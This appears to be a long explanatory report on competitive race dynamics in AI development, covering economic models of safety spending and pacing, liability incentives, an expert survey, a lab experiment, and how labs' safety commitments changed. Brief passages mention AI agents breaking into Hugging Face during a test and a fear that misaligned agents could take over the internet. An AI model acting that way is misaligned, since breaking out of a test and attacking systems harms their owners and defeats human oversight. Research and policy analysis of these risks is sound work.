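In the model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance (*X*ₚ) and safety (*X*ₛ). Performance is *p* = *BX*ₚ^β. The odds of avoiding a disaster are *s* = *AX*ₛ^α*p*^(−θ), so an *s* of 4 means four-to-one odds, or an 80% chance that the developer doesn't cause one. α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power, while *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises, so a high θ means a high safety tax.

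When the developers are identical, a higher price for computing power makes a disaster less likely if and only if

θ > α/β

If a developer doubles its computing power and divides it in the same proportions as before, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the odds fall by about 16%, so cheaper computing power raises the risk of disaster. When θ is 0.5 instead, the odds rise by about 19%, and a chip tax would raise the risk. Jensen and colleagues checked the result by computer for many combinations of values but didn't prove it. They also didn't estimate θ for real AI systems, so a government can't use the model to find out which case it is in.

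They found that subsidies are just as tricky. A huge subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the winner has room to be careful. But subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals often makes disaster more likely, possibly because the rivals cut corners to keep up.

### What carelessness costs

Customers do want safety in many products. A bank that lets an AI agent move money will pay more for one that doesn't invent account numbers. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are safe as well as capable. In such a market θ is low or even negative, and the safety tax disappears.

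Accidents are expensive as well. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The delay to its research may have cost far more. The August pause is part of the safety tax, but better security in July might have made some of the pause unnecessary.

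Governments can add to the cost of carelessness. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, had already demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). Since August 2026, European Union regulators have been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They can also restrict a model's access to the market (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block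 market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

Companies evidently take some notice of the legal and business risks. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its safety practices fit Californian and European law. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026). The filing also listed the chief executive's reputation as a business risk.

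If these costs are large and predictable enough, even a selfish company should be careful, and competition should reward the company that customers trust most. This is a serious objection to the race argument. This incentive probably explains much of the ordinary safety work companies do, such as making models more accurate and harder to trick.

Other commercial pressures work against safety. In *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026), the head of one technology company called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Investors may also see a commitment to safety as a cost. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose, and *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) suggests that this could lead some investors to value its shares less. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026),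 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down its willingness to accept real costs for safety.

### Harms that a company wouldn't pay for

Lawsuits and lost customers deter carelessness best when a harm is quick, visible and small enough for the company to pay for. In the Hugging Face case, the victim and the culprit were identifiable, and California sued within four months. A catastrophe could be slower, harder to trace or too large for the company to pay for.

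A company worth $200 billion might have a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than the $200 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $200 million a year. A precaution that removed the danger for $1 billion a year would be worth the money to the public but not to shareholders, even if courts made the company pay every dollar it had. A European fine wouldn't change this much, because the maximum for a company with a turnover of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, less than a thousandth of the damage.

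The incentive is even weaker because disasters are rare. A company that skips the precaution will almost certainly get through the year without one. It will look just as safe as its careful rival and have an extra billion dollars to spend. Its managers may sincerely conclude that the precaution was unnecessary.

Delay has a similar effect, because the people who made the decision may have left the company by the time anyone is hurt. It can also be hard to prove which developer was responsible, especially if a criminal used several companies' models.

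Customers put little pressure on developers to prevent harm to outsiders. A business that buys an AI model to do its accounts gets no direct benefit from a classifier that blocks bioweapons advice, and it may never notice if the developer removes it. Amodei worries that some companies have no such classifiers and that those that do could save money by dropping them. Amodei calls this an externality problem that no single company can solve by acting voluntarily. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. That omission is understandable because a share prospectus exists to warn investors, but the public has no equivalent document.

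Outside pressure can also produce the wrong kind of safety work. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a "rushed reasonable developer", which cares about the right things but has a competitor close behind. Such a developer will spend its limited safety budget on whatever reduces risk most for the money. But a developer that mainly wants to satisfy regulators, journalists or its own staff will choose whatever satisfies them, which may be visible but not very useful.

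### What the Delphi experts thought

The survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues provides some evidence on how people who study AI risk weigh these pressures. It ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. They rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

The experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. Their 16.6% estimate for catastrophe (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) fell to about 7% in the scenario with pragmatic safety measures, one of the largest falls for any of the 24 risks. The experts may have thought racing was relatively easy to restrain, but a risk that starts high also has more room to fall, and the researchers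 couldn't separate the two explanations. They had also left "pragmatic" vague, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

For nearly all the risks, the experts also rated users and the public as highly or extremely vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible for dealing with them. They usually rated the developers themselves as moderately to highly vulnerable, because of lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. Saeri and colleagues call this a *moral hazard*, a situation in which someone takes more risk because others bear much of the harm. In their view, the laws and liability rules that correct it in other dangerous industries were still new or missing in AI.

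People who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried about AI than their colleagues. The experts also answered before the Hugging Face break-in, the California lawsuit and the start of European enforcement. If they answered again today, they might be more optimistic because of the legal action, or less optimistic because of the break-in.

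## When rivals who fear a shared disaster can slow down together

A disaster big enough to ruin every AI company would ruin the one that caused it, so even a purely selfish company has a reason to hold back. That reason is weak if the company expects its rivals to carry on, since their systems could ruin it too. But if each company is willing to slow down provided the others do, they might all slow down without anyone forcing them.

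*Pacing* means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Several AI chief executives called for it in September 2026. The same month, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh asked in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* when profit-seeking companies would do it voluntarily.

### When pacing pays better than racing

The model has two companies. Each chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is full speed, and can change it at any time. The level of capability that people know how to handle safely also rises, at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do. While both companies stay at or below this safety threshold, there is no danger. Once either company passes it, the model applies a *hazard rate* λ, the chance per year of a disaster given that none has happened yet. A disaster ends both companies' profits for good.

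Each unit of a company's own capability raises its profit by a proportion α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by a smaller proportion β. When the two advance together, both therefore earn more. Suppose they start level at the threshold, the hazard above it is constant, and they discount future profits at a rate *r*:

- If both race, profits grow at α − β a year until a disaster ends them. The hazard works like extra discounting, so the future is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) times current yearly profit.
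- If both advance at speed *g*, profits grow at only *g*(α − β) a year, but there is no hazard. The future is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times current yearly profit.

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth the companies give up by slowing down, and the discount rate cancels out. If *g* is 0.5 and racing together would raise both companies' profits by 10% a year, pacing cuts that growth to 5%, so pacing is worthwhile if racing carries a hazard of at least 5% a year. With a discount rate of 15%, pacing is worth 10 years of current profit. Racing is worth 14.3 years at a hazard of 2%, 10 at 5%, and 7.7 at 8%.

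A real hazard would probably grow as the companies moved further past the threshold. The paper accounts for this with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard under which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the real, changing hazard. The same inequality then applies.

Five per cent a year is a high hazard, so selfish fear of a shared disaster is enough to slow these companies down only when the disaster is quite likely. At 4%, they would still rather race, even though that hazard adds up to a 33% chance of disaster within ten years. They accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. Companies that also cared about everyone else's losses would start pacing at a lower hazard, so good intentions help here.

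### Why racing can continue when both would prefer to pace

Even above that line, the companies can get stuck in a race. Suppose company B will race no matter what. If the two are level, company A achieves nothing by slowing down, because B's system creates the same danger. If A is one unit ahead, it can wait at the threshold until B catches up, which takes 1/(1 − *g*) years. By waiting, A avoids a total hazard of λ/(1 − *g*), but it gives up a unit of capability, which costs it α. Racing therefore remains A's best reply as long as

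λ ≤ (1 − *g*)α

This limit is higher because A would be slowing down alone. When both companies slow down, each loses some of its own growth but suffers less from its rival's. If α is 16% and β is 6%, with *g* still at 0.5, there are three regions:

| Yearly hazard | What the companies can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing |
| 5% to 8% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 8% | Only pacing |

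Below 5%, no promise to pace can hold, because either company would earn more by breaking it, whatever its rival did. Between 5% and 8%, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. In one of the paper's numerical examples, evenly matched companies would each be 16% better off pacing together than racing. But a company with a small lead that slows down while its rival races ends up 1.5% worse off than if it had raced.

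The threat of a race can also keep both companies restrained. Each company can keep a slow pace as long as the other does, and race forever if the other cheats. This threat is credible in the middle region because racing would be each company's best response to a rival that races.

Pacing requires the leader to let its rival catch up before they go on together, which a chief executive might find hard to explain to shareholders. It also works only if the companies aren't already too far above the threshold. If they are, a pause means a long wait during which profits stop growing and the existing systems stay dangerous, so the leader prefers to race on. Two companies that would have paced if they had started early may therefore find it no longer worthwhile. Nobody knows where the real threshold is, so it is hard for companies to tell whether they have already passed it.

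Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two lines in the example fall from 5% and 8% to 2% and 3.2%. The companies use the improvement to go faster, as in the models of risk compensation, but they avoid adding danger by keeping to the threshold.

### Why hidden models make pacing harder

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals may not know how advanced a company's latest models are. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a case in which companies deploy each model a fixed *L* years after building it. In this case, rivals see a model only when it is deployed, and only deployed models earn profits or create danger.

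A company that cheats can race for *L* years before its rival finds out. By then it has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which it keeps even if the rival starts racing too. With a constant hazard, let *a* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ and *b* = *r* − α + β + λ. Cheating is then worth

(1 − e^(−*aL*))/*a* + e^(−*aL*)/*b*

times the profit level at which it starts to pay off, and pacing holds if this is no more than 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)). With the same numbers as before, the longest delay at which pacing survives is:

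| Yearly hazard | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 5.1% | 4 months |
| 5.5% | 1.8 years |
| 6% | 3.9 years |
| 7% | 10.2 years |
| 8% or more | Any |

Secrecy matters most when pacing is only just worthwhile. Most of these delays look generous because the growth rates behind them are modest. If profits, danger and discounting all moved ten times as fast, the delays would be a tenth as long, and 1.8 years would become about two months.

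Companies could shorten the delay by letting outsiders see their internal models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that an evaluator such as METR, which studies what AI systems can do and how they might cause harm, could work inside companies and track their progress. This would also help with a danger that the paper's model leaves out, which is that AI models can cause harm before anyone deploys them, as when agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test.

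### Trust and slow news

Noticing that a rival has slowed down and believing beforehand that it will are separate problems. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies both, using a model in which companies can't restart development once they have stopped. In the model, the danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends when both companies stop. They keep earning money from what they have already built.

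If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends, provided the danger of continuing eventually outweighs the gain. A company whose rival has stopped will continue only while another month of development would raise its profits by a larger percentage than that month's chance of disaster. Once the chance of disaster reaches that percentage, either company can stop, knowing that the other will see it and have no reason to continue.

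If companies are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium, because a company that stops falls behind while its rival's racing keeps both in danger. But in the paper's main numerical example, if its rates are yearly, this requires an average delay of more than 15 years. The hazard there is 100% a year, so racing companies can expect to survive for only about a year, and a company would gain by stopping even if its rival took years to notice. With a hazard of 60%, the critical delay is still 7 years. In such extreme danger, slow detection alone seems a fairly small obstacle, as long as the companies trust each other.

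Lack of trust is worse. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that the other company is a "crazy type" that will never stop. It wouldn't have to be crazy or malicious. A company that sincerely believed its technology was safe would behave in the same way, so a responsible developer that misjudges the risk can play this part. In the main example, with an average delay of two years:

- If each company thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that the other would be willing to stop, they always race until disaster.
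- Between 9% and 17%, they may both stop immediately or both race forever, depending on what they expect.
- Above 17%, stopping first can be worth the gamble, and endless racing becomes less and less likely as trust grows.

Those thresholds are low only because the danger is so extreme. If the hazard is 60% a year instead of 100%, companies always race when they estimate the chance at below about 38%.

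Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make things worse before it makes them better. Suppose each company thinks there is an 8% chance that the other would stop. If the news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, both can stop immediately. If it takes between 7 months and 2.3 years, they always race, because each can now wait to hear that the other has stopped before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will follow quickly. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm if companies barely trust each other.

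Much also depends on whether the danger ends when development does. If finished systems stay dangerous, a company stops only when the profit growth from further development falls to

λ′/(*r* + λ)

where λ′ is how fast development is raising the hazard. Suppose it is raising it by 3 percentage points a year and *r* is 10%. A company facing a 5% hazard stops when its profit growth falls to 20% a year, but one facing a 50% hazard carries on until growth falls to 5%. The company in greater danger is less cautious because it has less of a future to protect. Fear of a shared disaster thus restrains companies poorly if they think that disaster is coming anyway. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* doesn't have this problem because a pause there gives safety research time to remove the danger.

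### What a common speed limit might achieve

Gan uses a model to estimate the value of slowing down together. It covers the period between an AI that can automate a lab's machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and research on more capable AI. The danger rises with capability and speed and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the value of all of them. Labs that finish early are more likely to win a commercial prize.

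| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| All follow the best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| All follow the best common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The figures in the top row are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs use 50% of their computing power for capability research, and then adjusted the advantage of finishing early until the labs in the model would choose that figure. In the adjusted model, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5.

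The other rows are results that depend on those assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%, the best common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The model shows how much labs facing such odds could gain by slowing down together. Because the 75% is assumed, the model is not independent evidence that an AI race has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

The labs' incentives differ because of what each counts. Acting together, they would accept another month's delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the whole period, by at least their monthly discount rate *r*, which is 0.25%. A lab acting alone requires a reduction of

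*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

With three labs, *N* is 3. The prize makes up half of the industry's value, so π is 0.5, and κ, which measures the advantage of finishing early, is 0.075 per month. The total is about 8.3%, or 33 times as much. The discount rate is multiplied by three because each lab's own speed accounts for only a third of the danger. The rest reflects what a lab loses by letting rivals get ahead in the contest for the prize. That loss is so large partly because Gan chose κ to produce a fast race.

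The common rule would nearly halt capability research, with labs spending less than a thousandth of their computing power on it. They would get to the end only because the model assumes that their computing power keeps doubling every six months, growing nearly 3,000-fold over 69 months. Investors might not pay for that growth if the AI systems were barely improving. The bottom row is more politically realistic, but its 47% chance of catastrophe is still terrible.

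One lab's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If a single lab cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. Even this estimate may be optimistic. In the model, rivals can respond to a small slowdown by speeding up if the prize is small enough compared with the rest of a lab's value.

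Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also leaves the risk high. When every lab must devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the racing labs raise their capability research to 75%, leaving nothing for customers, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54%. With the same safety requirement and a common rule on speed, the chance is about 4%. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord of September 2026, in which companies promised safety controls and audits but no speed limit.

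By contrast, if the labs shared all their research at once, their average spending on capability research would fall to 0.06%, the same as under the common rule. Making the prize independent of speed would by itself leave it at 0.33%, because each lab would still control only a third of the danger.

Gan finds that a voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't hold. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one level of research for the whole period, so it can't threaten to speed up if another lab cheats. Such threats can sustain pacing between 5% and 8% in the earlier example, so Gan's result doesn't necessarily contradict *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Real companies can react to cheating, though perhaps not quickly enough in a period of only 18 months.

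Cooperation also becomes more fragile as the number of companies grows. If a company has four rivals and each is independently 90% likely to be willing to stop, the chance that all four are willing is only 66%. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race when there are more than a critical number of them, even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. The researchers find that mergers, limits on resources, ways for firms to commit themselves, and the entry of a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances. In their model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI riskier depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number.

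### What happens if companies copy whatever works

The companies in these models calculate far ahead, but real managers may imitate competitors who seem to be doing well. Evolutionary models represent this imitation. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers that race in pairs and tend to copy strategies that earn more. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and some start carefully and then copy their opponent's last move.

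A careless developer advances *s* times as fast as a careful one but has a probability *p* of a setback that destroys its gains. When the race is short and the final prize is all that matters, the results follow from comparing average gains per unit of time. Count the prize as 1:

- Two careful developers share it and get 1/2 each.
- Two careless ones finish *s* times as fast and get *s*(1 − *p*)/2 each on average.
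- If a careless developer meets a careful one, it gets *s*(1 − *p*) and the careful one gets nothing.

Two careful developers do better than two careless ones when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. But a developer equally likely to face a careful or a careless rival does better by being careful only when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). If carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When *p* is between them, carelessness spreads by imitation, even though everyone in the race would be better off if all were careful. When *p* is above 78%, carelessness dies out without regulation.

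Han and colleagues found the same limits when a setback also hurts the other developers in the race. Below 33%, carelessness makes developers better off on average, but that average leaves out the many other people a catastrophe would hurt. If the final prize is far away, steady income along the way matters more, and careful developers can do well at risks that would have led to carelessness in a short race.

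### What people did in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested similar ideas in an experiment with two-player races. An unsafe move took a player further than a safe one and earned 1.4 points more, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the points if they tied.

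A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of the player's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers recruited 471 people, and their main regressions used 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

The researchers had registered their two failed predictions in advance, one about the difference between the 60% and 90% groups and the other about people's attitude to risk. They added the 10% group later. Its players chose the unsafe move significantly more often than players in either of the other groups, so the size of the risk had some effect.

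The rules may explain why the 60% and 90% groups looked so similar. In a nine-round game, two players who always move safely get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins the whole prize with only a small chance of a setback, and can expect about 103 points with a 60% maximum or 99 with a 90% maximum. The temptation to make that one move is therefore nearly the same, even though two players who always move unsafely can expect only 27 points each with the 60% maximum and 7 with the 90% maximum. With the 10% maximum, they can expect 61 each, slightly more than if both always moved safely.

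The clearest pattern the researchers found afterwards was that players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had just made one. The odds were about 2.4 times as high in a regression that included the players' last moves and positions. But the estimate depends on the statistical method. When the regression lets the effect of the opponent's last move depend on the player's own, the figure is about 1.9 for players whose last move was safe. In a similar regression that also allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, that figure is about 1.3 and just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Part of what looks like copying may therefore come from differences between pairs.

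The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker still, although the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, begins with that claim. When both players had just moved safely, those further behind were more likely to switch to an unsafe move. This tendency was barely significant when the regression included players' first-round choices (*p* = 0.048) and not significant without them (*p* = 0.113).

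A game played by volunteers can show whether people react to a rival as a theory assumes. If the copying in this experiment holds up, it would suggest that one unsafe choice can lead to another even when neither player particularly likes risk, which is relevant to companies because people run them.

The experiment can't show how often an AI company would cut precautions, or by how much. Its players made quick decisions for small stakes and couldn't negotiate. A company has engineers who can object, a board, lawyers, a reputation and months to think. It also has investors and far more money at stake, which could make it more careful or less. A version in which one player's gamble could wipe out both players' points would test more directly whether fear of a shared disaster makes rivals slow down.

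## What companies did with their promises to slow down or stop

AI companies have now made enough promises to slow down or stop that people can compare the models of racing and pacing with what happened. The comparison is difficult because a company can blame competition for a decision it wanted to make anyway. Asking what the company would have done without rivals helps show whether competition caused the decision or was an excuse, though the evidence is usually indirect.

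### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was based on "if-then" commitments. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, so it would have to stop if its safety work fell behind.

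For a while, these promises seemed to work. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its safety policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content, which became part of ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards it activated in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's, which suggests that rivalry doesn't always lower standards. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be more careful. But its example wasn't the only influence, since the British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

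Anthropic loosened some details of its commitments. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the few employees capable of such a theft hardly affected the risks ASL-3 was meant to address. That reasoning may be right, and it has nothing to do with competitors, but the change also made the standard easier to meet.

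The main change came in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the promise to stop regardless of what others did, citing a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the field's pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was preparing for a race it expected rather than responding to a rival that had overtaken it during a pause.

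Anthropic also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals:

- Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".
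- The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, so Anthropic couldn't count on it to make other companies take the same precautions.

Despite all this, a company with no rivals could have kept its promise by waiting for better tests and better security, however long they took. Competition made waiting look pointless or even harmful, so it was probably a real cause. But stopping would have cost Anthropic a lot of revenue even if every other company had stopped too, which gave it a motive to find the argument about rivals convincing.

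### What Anthropic still promises

An appendix to the new policy lists what Anthropic will do in three situations. It uses "highly capable" for models that could, among other things, dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
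| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each about two months away from a highly capable model, and one rival has poor safeguards. Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and can't show that all its competitors are safe, so neither promise to delay applies. Yet the race models predict the most dangerous behaviour in a close race with a careless rival.

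The appendix supports the view that competition was a real cause of the change, because Anthropic says it would still stop if it had a big enough lead. But nobody can check whether it would stop until it has that lead. The promise to match careful competitors could also help if other companies made similar promises and could prove they were keeping them. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

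Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still listed this version as the latest in December. "Strongly consider" is much weaker than "will", though Anthropic later delayed a training run without saying that any of the three situations applied.

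The promises also depend on a definition that keeps changing. In February, Anthropic defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. By July, the definition required either that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that progress had doubled for reasons that plausibly included automated research. Anthropic decided not to count a case where AI tools kept progress steady when it would otherwise have halved, because the trend might well continue without accelerating. It said that the threshold had proved difficult to define. That is believable, but the promise binds Anthropic less tightly if the company can rewrite the condition that triggers it.

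Anthropic did make it harder to use competition as a casual excuse for going ahead. If it decides to go ahead largely because other companies' systems already pose similar risks, it must say what it knows about its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve.

### OpenAI's clause and its shorter tests

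OpenAI had already allowed for a similar decision in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks. It wrote that it might relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change publicly and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

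These conditions would stop two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other if both followed them. But one careless company could still lead the others to weaken their protections. If a rival releases a model with almost no protection against bioweapons misuse, OpenAI could greatly weaken its own protection and still be the more careful of the two. The main limit on how far it could go is the requirement not to add meaningfully to overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it meets that requirement.

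A clause like this gives permission in advance, so it isn't evidence that competition has changed a company's behavior. Cuts in testing time are better evidence. In *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (July 2024), the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. It presented the model one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that competition with Google influenced the date.

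The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025) that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Two years later, some testers of a newer model, o3, had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient.

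Automation and competition could both explain the shorter tests. Automation can shorten a test without making it worse, but it doesn't explain why testers who want more time can't have it. Competition seems a likely cause of that. But a company without rivals would also want to start earning money from a finished model, so it might have hurried anyway to some extent.

### Trying to slow down together

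If companies hurry only because of one another, they should welcome a way to slow down together, and several of their leaders have said they would. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that a somewhat slower pace would be better for society but would require coordination. Amodei, on the same panel, said that he would also prefer more time, but that geopolitical rivals were building the same technology about as fast. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and they could work that out.

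In June, Anthropic published an essay about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors. The company suggested an international mechanism for slowing or pausing development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic loosely compared the mechanism to treaties on nuclear missiles and said the leading labs would have to take part and prove they had slowed.

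The next month, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

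The statement is strong evidence that many people inside the companies feel trapped in a race, but weaker evidence that they are, because people who work on something dangerous have a motive to believe it would happen without them. The statement asked for an option to slow down at some point, so someone could sign it without wanting to slow down immediately.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for slower progress now. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could attempt. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

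The plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to doing this whatever others did.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Other leaders responded quickly. In *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, Murphy (2026) reported that the head of OpenAI and Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, supported the call. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called this a rare moment of agreement between the major labs, but noted that other forces were still pushing them to speed up.

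### Why agreement didn't become a speed limit

Competitors that agree to hold back a product risk breaking the law. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the kind of pause Anthropic had suggested. The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, bans companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

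Safety may not be a good enough defence under antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court replied that nobody can defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The argument for pacing is close to the one the court rejected. A court might be more willing to accept a shared technical standard than an agreement to build less, but a company's lawyers would have good reason to worry.

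Amodei accepted that some useful kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support. But antitrust law doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone, or companies from asking the government to limit them all. Antitrust law therefore helps explain why the companies haven't signed a pacing agreement, but not why each continues at its present speed.

On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Outside auditors might eventually help companies trust one another enough to slow down, but for now a company can keep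 every commitment in the Accord and still develop AI as fast as it likes.

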